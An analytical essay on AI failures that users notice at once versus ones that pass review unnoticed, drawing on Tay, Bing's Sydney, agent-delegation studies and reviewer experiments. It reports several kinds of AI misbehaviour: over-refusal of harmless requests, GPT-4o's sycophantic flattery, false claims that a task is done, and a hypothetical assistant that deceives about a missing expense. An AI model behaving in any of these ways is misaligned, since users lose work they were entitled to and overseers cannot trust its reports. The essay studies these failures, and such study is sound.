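# Self-evident and silent AI failures, and what it costs when a failure goes unnoticed

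## From offensive chatbots to delegated work

Some AI failures are easier to notice than others. A self-evident failure is one that an ordinary user can recognise from the output alone, as when a chatbot answers a polite question with a slur. A silent failure is one that the people and checks meant to catch it mistake for success, at least for a time. For example, an AI system may base a ten-page market analysis on a misread spreadsheet, and the reader may notice nothing wrong and send it to a colleague who also notices nothing.

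The distinction matters more now than it did a few years ago because people use AI differently. In 2023, most people who used a language model talked to it and read each reply as it came. By late 2026, many also give it work to do and look mainly at the result.

### Models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing. Given a passage, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word (or fragment of a word), and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the program can continue almost any text in a way that fits. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of extending it.

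True statements usually fit a text better than false ones, so a well-trained model is often right, but a wrong number can fit a sentence as well as a right one. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines. That is a little too strong, since developers do train models on problems with checkable answers, and it helps, but it fairly describes why errors tend to be well written.

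A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text. Chatbots are older than today's language models, but most current ones consist of a language model behind a chat window. The user reads each reply before typing the next message.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, and returns a result. The tools are other pieces of software, such as programs that open files or run code. The model writes an instruction for a tool, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the outcome, and the model writes the next instruction. This loop continues until the model writes a closing message, which typically describes what it did. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. The study uses much the same definition as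 the one here, an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

Any of these systems fails at a task when its result does not do what the person legitimately asked for. A chatbot that declines to help with a poisoning has not failed, because the request was not legitimate. Judging success also requires looking beyond the output. For example, a total has to be checked against the receipts.

The reviewer is whoever or whatever applies that standard and decides whether to accept the work. It can be the user, a colleague, an automated test (a program that runs the work and compares the result with the expected one) or another AI. In an ordinary chat, the user is the reviewer, usually without thinking of it that way.

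### Failures anyone could see

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay based its replies partly on what other users wrote to it. It soon began posting inflammatory and offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down 16 hours after the launch. The company blamed trolls who had deliberately fed it abuse. Finding that cause took some investigation, but anyone who read the posts could tell that Microsoft had not meant to publish them.

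Seven years later, Microsoft was embarrassed again, this time by a far more capable system. In February 2023 it added a chat mode, built on a large language model, to its search engine, Bing. Users found that long conversations could bring out a strange persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, published a conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Here too, anyone could see the failure by reading the transcript.

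Refusals of harmless requests were a less dramatic but more common problem. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refused ones that merely resembled them. *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of prompts for measuring this, defines over-refusal as refusing to give a helpful response even when a safe and plausible one is possible. Its examples include a request for Harry Potter's criminal history and a question from the owner of a small shop about which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shop owner who gets a lecture on theft instead of an answer loses only a minute and can see that the model has failed.

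These incidents are over and the products have changed, but over-refusal has not gone away, and researchers were still publishing ways to reduce it in September 2026. In one of those papers, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human raters were told to count as a refusal any response that looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. A hurried reader could mistake such a response for an answer, so even a refusal can go unnoticed.

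Famous AI failures are all failures that somebody noticed. If a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly wrong advice in 2016, it probably did not make the news, and nobody can say with much confidence how common such cases were. The history therefore shows how self-evident failures come to light and how fast companies react to them, but it is poor evidence that early systems rarely failed in other ways.

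### Handing over the whole task

Programmers were the first to pass whole tasks to agents in large numbers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. These figures are from early 2026 and cover one product. Use has kept growing since then. Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

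Experienced users still pay attention to Claude Code's work. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems right, but it makes supervision depend on failures being visible. Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Users see least during the long ones, and the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

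The most recent figures on longer work come from OpenAI, which measures how its own researchers use agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks are worth handing over, rather than from better agents. OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for their users.

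The 46% leaves out every task in which a person stepped in, including those that ended well, so the other 54% were not all failures. OpenAI's earlier report from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Someone who steps in has seen at least a little of how the work is going, but when nobody does, the researcher may have seen only the request and the result.

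There is also too much agent work for anyone to watch. The Rundown AI reported that in October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or more than 45 hours, per researcher per day. Heavy users probably pull that average up, and presumably agents spend some of the time waiting for experiments to finish, but even a quarter of that figure would be longer than one person's working day.

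Errors in this sort of work are harder to notice than Tay's offensive posts. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error (a plus where a minus belonged, or the reverse) had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Finding the sign error required following the argument closely enough to see that one step did not hold. The error came to light quickly, in mathematics that OpenAI had published for others to examine, but most of what agents produce for an office or a software team has far fewer readers.

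The change has gone less far outside the AI companies, but it shows up in surveys. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), the research group Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. It found that 20% now have AI do all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1% of respondents. AI still does only part of most tasks. Even in software design, where it does the most, 10% of the workers who do that task said AI handles most or all of it.

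Epoch AI also asked what workers do with the output. They used 66% of it unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI warns against treating the amount of editing as a measure of quality. The amount of editing also doesn't show whether workers checked the output, because a worker who smooths out a clumsy sentence may or may not have compared its figures with the source.

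### The expenses example

In a hypothetical example, an office worker comes back from a conference with six expenses and asks an AI assistant for the total, which she will copy into a reimbursement form.

| Expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Train | $86.40 |
| Hotel | $318.00 |
| Taxi | $23.50 |
| Dinner | $41.75 |
| Conference fee | $195.00 |
| Printing | $12.60 |

The correct total is $677.25. Suppose one assistant says it cannot help with financial records and suggests she consult an accountant. She knows this is a silly answer, so she adds up the column on her phone and perhaps complains to a colleague about the software.

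Suppose another assistant leaves out the dinner and replies with a tidy sentence giving the total as $635.50, a plausible amount for a conference trip. She would find the mistake if she added the column herself, but she asked the assistant so that she would not have to. She copies $635.50 into the form, and a manager who has seen many such forms approves it.

Both assistants have failed at the same task, so a simple count would give each of them one failure. If 100 workers make the same kind of request, an old version of the assistant might refuse 10 of them and give 2 a wrong total, a failure rate of 12%. The developer works on the refusals, and the new version refuses 1 worker and gives 2 a wrong total, which lowers the failure rate to 3%. The developer can truthfully announce that failures are down by three quarters, but all of the improvement came from failures that workers could see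 for themselves, and there are as many wrong totals as before.

These numbers do not include how much a wrong total costs compared with a refusal, or how many wrong totals somebody catches before the money moves. They also don't account for changes in workers' behaviour. People who no longer run into refusals might start handing over the whole department's accounts, or stop glancing at the receipts. The stakes of using such an assistant, meaning the expected harm per task including harm from unnoticed failures, depend on all of these. If obvious failures become rare while failures that pass for finished work remain, do the stakes fall along with the failure rate?

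## What makes a failure self-evident or silent

Whether a lower failure rate also lowers the stakes depends on how many of the remaining failures go unnoticed. The definitions of self-evident and silent failures therefore need to be precise enough to classify individual failures.

A failure is self-evident if an ordinary user would recognise it at once, without checking. The ordinary user is the person the output is for, with the knowledge such a person usually has. By this test, the suggestion to consult an accountant is a self-evident failure, but the total of $635.50 is not. If the assistant had written $63,550, the worker would have noticed the error immediately, because that is far too much for a short conference trip.

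A silent failure must go unnoticed by the people and checks "meant to catch it", meaning those responsible for accepting or rejecting the work, here the worker and her manager. If an auditor finds the missing dinner two years later, the failure was silent until then.

Some failures fit neither definition. Suppose the expenses software compares each form with the worker's company card and rejects hers. She could not have seen the mistake from the reply, so it was not self-evident, and a check caught it, so it was not silent either. Programmers often see this when an AI writes code with a bug that hardly anyone would spot by reading, and an automated test fails a few seconds later. A failure can also fit both definitions, if the people who would recognise it at a glance are not the people reviewing it.

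### Who looks, with what check, and by when

The assistant's reply is the same in all of these versions of the $635.50 story. The failure is silent if the worker copies the figure and the manager approves it, but not if she adds up the column or the software compares the form with her card. So nobody can tell from the output alone whether a failure will be silent. If the software makes the comparison at the end of the month, after the company has paid, it finds the mistake too late to stop the payment.

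Two quantities capture this better than a yes-or-no label. The chance of notice is the probability that someone catches a failure before anyone relies on the result. The time to discovery is how long a failure stands before anyone recognises it. If T is the time to discovery and D is the time until someone relies on the result, then:

chance of notice = P(T < D)

A refusal that the user reads has a T of a few seconds and a chance of notice close to 1. For the wrong total, both quantities depend on the worker's and the manager's habits. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the worker adds the column herself and a 10% chance that the manager checks the form against the receipts. If these chances are independent, both people miss the mistake with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance of notice is 28%. I expect the real figure is lower in most offices, since people tend to check the totals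 that look odd. If the worker and the manager both do that, they will both accept $635.50, and a second reviewer adds very little.

A kind of failure has some chance of being noticed under a particular review process, but any single failure is either noticed or silent. If a check catches nine out of ten wrong totals, the tenth is still silent. Some failures are never discovered, so an average time to discovery calculated from known cases leaves out the ones that stay hidden longest.

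A failure may also leave no output to look at. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, labelled 24 incidents from Wu's own AI assistant, which runs scheduled jobs and sends the results as messages. In 16 of them, a reader of the output could not have noticed anything wrong. In some of these, somebody had forgotten a step in setting up a job, and a user could discover the failure only by expecting a report and realising that it never came. The incidents come from one person's system, and Wu collected them because they had gone unnoticed, so the two-thirds share is not an estimate for AI systems in general.

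### Honest failure, false success and deception

The $635.50 figure could also come from an honest failure, in which the agent leaves a task undone and says so. Suppose the assistant writes that it could not read the dinner receipt and that the other five expenses come to $635.50. The worker adds the $41.75 for dinner and carries on. Honest failures are usually easy to notice because the agent announces them, but if the announcement is on page nine of a report and the reader stops at page two, the failure is still silent.

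False success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the records show that it is not. For example, an agent might report submitting an expenses form that is still in the drafts folder. If the worker opens the folder straight away, the failure isn't silent, even though the claim is false. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a real case in which a weekly review job failed to get a response from its language model, and a fallback script filled the report with leftover headings. The job's status file recorded that the model had done the work, and the report looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

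No language model wrote that report, and nobody designed the script to mislead anyone. A silent failure needs no intent, whereas deliberate deception requires the system to have the truth available in some form and to produce its output to make someone believe otherwise. Suppose the assistant's working notes record that the dinner receipt was missing and that the worker would be annoyed to hear it, and the assistant then tells her that the total covers all six expenses. The form is wrong by the same $41.75 as before. If she gets suspicious and asks for a list of what was included, an assistant that had merely skipped a line would probably expose the mistake, but a deceptive one might invent a sixth entry. Deception isn't always silent, though, since some lies are easy to see through.

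Small errors that don't affect the task are not failures. If the assistant writes "expences" and gives the correct total of $677.25, the worker has what she asked for, and it doesn't matter whether she notices the spelling. The same misspelling in a job application could be a failure, because the writing is part of what the person wanted.

A hidden flaw that has not yet done damage is harder to classify. Suppose an agent builds the worker a spreadsheet whose formula adds up only rows 1 to 20. Her trip has six expenses, so the total is right. Engineers call this flaw a dormant fault, and it becomes a failure when somebody enters a twenty-first expense. But if she asked for a spreadsheet that her whole department could use all year, the agent's work fails to meet her request from the day it arrives, and the failure is silent from then on even though every total so far has been correct.

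### Fail-stop, Byzantine and gray failures

Engineers of multi-computer systems have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A broken computer that keeps running and sends out wrong answers can do more harm than one that stops, because it can corrupt everything that depends on it. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed designing systems around a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. They treated this as achievable with high probability rather than with certainty.

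Engineers call the opposite extreme a Byzantine failure, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Schneider's 1990 tutorial, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, defines it as one in which a component can behave arbitrarily and maliciously, perhaps in collusion with other faulty components. An accidental wrong answer also counts, because the definition puts no limit on what a faulty component may do.

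The standard protection against component failure is to run the same program on several machines, and Schneider shows that this takes more machines when components can fail without stopping. If up to *t* machines may fail and every failure is fail-stop, *t* + 1 machines are enough, since any machine still giving answers is giving correct ones. If the failures may be Byzantine, the system needs 2*t* + 1 machines and has to take the majority answer. To survive one failure, it needs two machines in the fail-stop case and three in the Byzantine case. With only two machines, one might answer $677.25 and the other $635.50, and the system would have no way to choose between them.

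A refusal is roughly like a fail-stop failure, and a wrong total is roughly like a Byzantine one. Majority voting, the remedy for Byzantine failures, carries over less well to AI. It requires correct machines to give the same answer, which works for sums, but two good summaries of a report will differ in almost every sentence. It also requires the machines to fail independently, and several copies of one language model may all misread a blurred receipt in the same way.

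In older engineering literature, "silent failure" often means nearly the opposite of what it means in AI. It refers to a component that produces no output at all, and engineers may design a machine to be "fail-silent" so that it never sends out anything wrong.

The closest engineering relative of silent AI failure is gray failure, a term Huang and colleagues introduced for cloud computing. In a gray failure, a component has partly failed, and some parts of the system detect the problem while others register the component as healthy. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a machine with a faulty processor core. The machine passes every health check because the checks only test whether it responds, but the programs running on it become extremely slow.

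In a gray failure the user knows that something is wrong, but an AI failure may fool the user too. Wu introduced the term "fail-plausible" for cases where a system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fitting but false. In one case, error messages ended up in the material a language model was supposed to summarise, and the model produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received it as an ordinary news digest.

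Fail-plausible is a narrower idea than silent failure because it requires an internal error that is hidden by plausible text. An assistant may skip a receipt without producing an error message anywhere. If the user had known enough about Hugging Face to see that the digest was wrong, the failure would still have been fail-plausible in origin, but it would not have been silent.

### Omissions, partial answers and foreign languages

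A summary can fail even though every sentence in it is true. Suppose someone asks an AI to summarise a thirty-page lease before she signs it, and the summary leaves out a clause that lets the landlord end the lease at one month's notice. Any summary leaves out most of the original, so an omission is a failure only if the reader needed the missing part for her purpose, as she did here. She is unlikely to notice the omission from the summary alone, although someone who has rented several flats might wonder why there is nothing about a notice period. Anyone who has read the lease has a much better chance of noticing.

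A user can catch one failure and miss another in the same conversation. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, give the example of a user who corrects a factual error without noticing that the AI has dropped one of their requirements.

A partial answer that isn't labeled as partial works in much the same way, and software can produce one even when the language model writes nothing wrong. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) compares ways of handling tools that break in the middle of a task. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, follows a plan that a developer wrote in advance. In 3 of the 19 test scenarios, several failures combined in a way the plan did not cover. LangGraph skipped a step and completed the run without an error or a warning, and the output looked normal. The paper's own router searches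 for another route when a tool fails and, if none exists, explicitly passes the problem to a language model, which can settle for a lesser goal. The test is small and the paper is promoting its own router, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But the comparison shows that developers can choose whether a skipped step leaves a trace. If the final answer mentioned the missing step, it would be an honest failure.

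A failure in a foreign language can be both self-evident and silent. Suppose a shop in Ohio has a chatbot that answers customers in whatever language they use, and one day it replies to a customer in Polish with a slur. The customer notices immediately, so the failure is self-evident. Nobody at the shop reads Polish, so any staff who check the conversation log see a polite-looking paragraph, and for them the failure is silent until somebody complains. The time to discovery is a few seconds, because discovery by anyone counts, including the customer, but the shop had no chance of catching the slur before it did harm. An estimate of the chance that a failure will be noticed is therefore not much use unless it specifies who the reviewer is.

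### Flattery from GPT-4o

Something similar happened on a very large scale in April 2025. Over 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

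Sycophantic answers are a failure even when users like them. Someone who asks whether it is wise to put her savings into a friend's restaurant wants a judgement, and a model that would praise any plan doesn't give her one. She can't easily tell, because a good plan would have received the same praise. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint reporting experiments with 1,604 people, found that participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* covers 2,405 people and found that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility.

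OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness. Its prepared tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and in an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly on user approval and then relied on user approval to judge the result, which made the check poorly suited to catching flattery.

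People recognised ChatGPT's flattery as a problem by comparing answers. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) reported that users deliberately wrote prompts that sounded unintelligent and ChatGPT praised them anyway. Dozens of people posted examples on Reddit. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that complaints spread on social media over the weekend of 26 and 27 April. A flattering reply is hard to recognise as a failure until it is seen alongside many others that praise bad ideas.

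It is hard to say how long the problem took to discover. On 25 April, a day after the release began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with a user who had written that the model was "feeling very yes-man like lately". OpenAI says that the problem was clear two days later, on Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattery may have started earlier, though, because the update had only just arrived when the user wrote "lately", and the complaint may have been about a previous version.

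Those dates apply to the release as a whole. Someone who put savings into a restaurant that weekend because ChatGPT was enthusiastic might take years to learn that the advice was bad, and might never connect it with the update.

### Why skilled users have more recorded failures

If noticing a failure depends on the reviewer, then skilled and unskilled users of the same model should have different failures on record. Potts and Sudhof (2026) tested this in *A paradox of AI fluency*, using conversations between ChatGPT and people who had received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025 and had AI models annotate 26,958 of them.

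They then set aside two unusual groups: 4,335 conversations built on a viral prompt for the image generator Midjourney, and 1,654 that seem to have come from someone running a bot in a gaming chat. That left 20,969 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the users into four levels of fluency, based on behaviour such as refining a request over several turns. A group of AI models looked for signs of failure and judged whether the user had reacted to it.

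For the least fluent users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible, meaning that the user neither caught the problem nor reacted to it. For the most fluent users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 22.1% of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also give the share of failures that were fully visible, 12% for the least fluent and 59% for the most fluent. The remainder must be mixed conversations, where the user reacted to one problem and missed another. Multiplying these shares out gives approximate numbers per 1,000 conversations:

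| Per 1,000 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 240 | 640 |
| Visible only | 29 | 378 |
| Mixed | 6 | 121 |
| Invisible only | 205 | 141 |

The expenses example helps explain why the more skilled group looks so much worse on the headline figure. Suppose the assistant gives two workers the same wrong total of $635.50. One copies it into the form and closes the window. The other asks, "Does that include the dinner?", and the assistant apologises and gives the right total. The second conversation is easy to identify as a failure because it contains a complaint, a correction and an apology. It still counts as a failure after the correction, because Potts and Sudhof define success as a conversation with no sign of failure anywhere. The first worker has no failure on record, despite using the wrong total.

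Fluent users also ask for harder things. On a five-point scale of task complexity, their conversations averaged 3.1, against 1.5 for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof separated the effects of fluency and task complexity with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the contribution of one factor while holding others constant. For tasks of equal complexity and conversations of equal length, greater fluency was associated with more success and with more visible failures. More complex tasks made failures less visible.

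If the table's mixed conversations count as well, about 262 in every 1,000 of the most fluent users' conversations contained at least one failure that the user let pass, compared with 211 for the least fluent. Harder tasks probably account for much of the difference. Still, the study is stronger evidence for fluent users catching a larger share of failures than for their ending up with fewer unnoticed ones.

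The comparison is also partly circular. The annotating model rated people as fluent partly because they questioned and refined the AI's answers, and a failure counts as visible when the user reacts to it, so some link between fluency and visible failures was bound to appear. An invisible failure is also not quite the same as a silent one. The shop owner who gets a lecture on theft and closes the window knows the chatbot failed, but her case would count as invisible because she typed nothing to show it. A wrong answer that fooled both the user and the annotating models would count as a success.

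## Why people accept plausible wrong work

Researchers can't determine from chat logs which wrong answers fooled people. A more direct method is to plant a known mistake, called a seeded error, in a piece of work and count the reviewers who find it. Such experiments, several of them from 2026, and forty years of research on people who supervise machines explain fairly well why a manager approves $635.50. Laziness is a smaller part of the reason than one might expect.

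### Judging work by how it looks

People who can't tell directly whether a result is correct rely on cues such as a neat layout, a believable amount or a passed test. These cues are useful when a person did the work, since a colleague who took care over the layout probably took care over the sums too. They are much less useful when a language model did it, because the model presents a wrong total as neatly as a right one. Most reviewers learned to rely on these cues by checking work done by people.

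In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One described asking an agent to build something, trying out a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Another looked into an agent's work only when something wasn't working. Checking only then catches self-evident failures but hardly any silent ones. Interviews probably understate the problem because people can't recall failures they never noticed.

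### Trust that grows with every success

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem among the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a plant because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automatic system for failures. The paper cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened there. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

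Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor a machine less because it has been reliable. One of the twelve interviewees said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Fifty correct totals from the expenses assistant give the worker good reason to expect the next one to be correct, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. An assistant that gets 2 totals in 100 wrong still has a 36% chance of getting fifty in a row right (0.98⁵⁰), so a perfect run hardly distinguishes it from a much better one. The worker also can't be sure that all fifty were correct, because she may have missed an error. If she accepted a wrong total, she remembers it as correct, so the silent failure increases her trust in the assistant, whereas a refusal would have reduced it.

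Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can "camouflage" a fault in a plant by compensating for it, so the readings stay normal until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge's conclusion that "automatic systems should fail obviously" is close to the fail-stop idea that Schlichting and Schneider published the same year. Plant operators watch a continuous process, while users of AI mostly receive finished work. The half-hour limit may therefore not apply to AI users, but the effect of a long run of success probably does.

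### Missing what is rare

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was only sometimes present. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, describes it as hard to reduce.

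Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether fourteen breast-imaging specialists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found the same seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, so the signs of those seven were visible. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the single sitting was an experiment. But that difference should have made them more careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were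 real.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The usual explanation is that people raise the bar for saying "yes" when the answer is nearly always "no". In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue that people's attention drifts. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in half for the rest. After one in four displays, they asked whether the participant had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The study relied on participants' own reports of their attention, and its targets were more common than cancers are in a screening clinic. If this explanation holds, though, telling reviewers to be stricter will not help much.

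It would be easy to conclude that a more accurate AI is more dangerous because its errors are rarer. Wolfe's figures don't support that, as a calculation per 1,000 searches shows:

| Searches that contain a target | Targets per 1,000 searches | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

When targets are rarer, people miss a larger share of them but a smaller number, because there are far fewer to miss. Rarity is a problem when the reviewer's sense of how often errors occur falls faster than the errors do. That could happen if an assistant stops refusing requests and producing garbled replies but gives as many wrong totals as before. The worker would think the assistant had almost stopped failing and would check its work less carefully. These experiments don't test that case, since they changed how often targets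 really appeared. They also told people what to look for, whereas someone reading an AI's market analysis doesn't know what form a mistake will take, or whether there is one.

### What checking costs

Checking takes time, and saving time is usually the reason for using the AI. Suppose it takes the worker a minute to add up her six receipts, that a minute of her time is worth 50 cents, and that a wrong total costs her the $41.75 for the dinner. If the check always finds the mistake, it pays for itself when

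chance of a wrong total × $41.75 > $0.50

which means when more than about 1.2% of totals are wrong. With 2 wrong totals in 100, she should check. If the assistant improves to 1 in 100, checking costs more than it saves, and she is right to stop. Every wrong total that remains will then go into the form.

Longer work takes much more time to check. Checking a ten-page analysis properly can take nearly as long as writing it, so the reviewer may gain nothing from using the AI. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people did worse with a computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed took a reasonable approach and checked only when the task mattered.

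The weak point in this reasoning is that the worker can estimate the chance of a wrong total only from the errors she has noticed. If she rarely checks, her estimate will be too low and will seem to confirm that checking is a waste of time.

### Thirty-six people and an agent that was sometimes wrong

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on programmers, because they could determine objectively whether a program was correct. Each of 36 participants, aged 19 to 35 and mostly of intermediate skill in Python, did six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, a small piece of a program with a single job. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that came with the task. In the remaining two it had a visible failure, meaning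 it failed those checks.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Their code had to pass the automatic checks before they could move on. The instructions made clear that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then did three more.

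In one task, a function was supposed to calculate what each gym member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Another function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. (One participant did nothing on the final task.) Nine of the twelve people who had the billing defect fixed it, but only one of the twelve who had the timetable defect did. Because the rate varied so much by task, a different set of six defects might have given a very different figure.

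Hardly anyone simply took the agent's word for it. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something to evaluate the code beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| How far the reviewer got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some extra check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
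| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28.

The largest loss comes between the top two rows. In 23 cases the participant's extra check was generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to "check" its own code. On the billing task, these checks would be unlikely to reveal the error. A test with a cancelled charge would look sensible but would be unlikely to reveal it either, because the function handled cancellations correctly. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a reviewer has to suspect that refunds might be the problem.

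In five of the 35 cases where a participant had produced output that could expose the defect, the participant still missed it. People who ran a test and saw no crash may have taken that as a pass, although the study doesn't establish what they were thinking.

Participants were also usually confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, and it barely changed after they saw their first-round results. A manager who asked "Are you sure?" would learn very little from the answer. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful, since participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on the defects they caught and 3.49 on those they missed.

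Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect, against 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have been enough to find the defect. Where participants fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% against 43%, which fits with reading and thinking.

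Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, whereas Potts and Sudhof found that fluent users let a smaller share of failures pass. Familiarity with AI may matter less than knowing the subject and being inclined to question the answer.

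Participants caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback between the rounds, practice, or both may explain the improvement. After learning they had failed a task, one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Few office workers are told which of the results they accepted were wrong.

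Dissanayake and colleagues report no fix rate for visible failures to compare with the 39%, only that participants readily identified them. The design almost guaranteed this, because a comment beside the failed check explained the fault and nobody could go on to the next task until the checks passed. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much better people are at noticing visible failures than silent ones. Visible failures could still be hard to fix. One participant sent the agent ten messages and ran the checks six times on a visible failure at the end of the session, and the outcome was not recorded.

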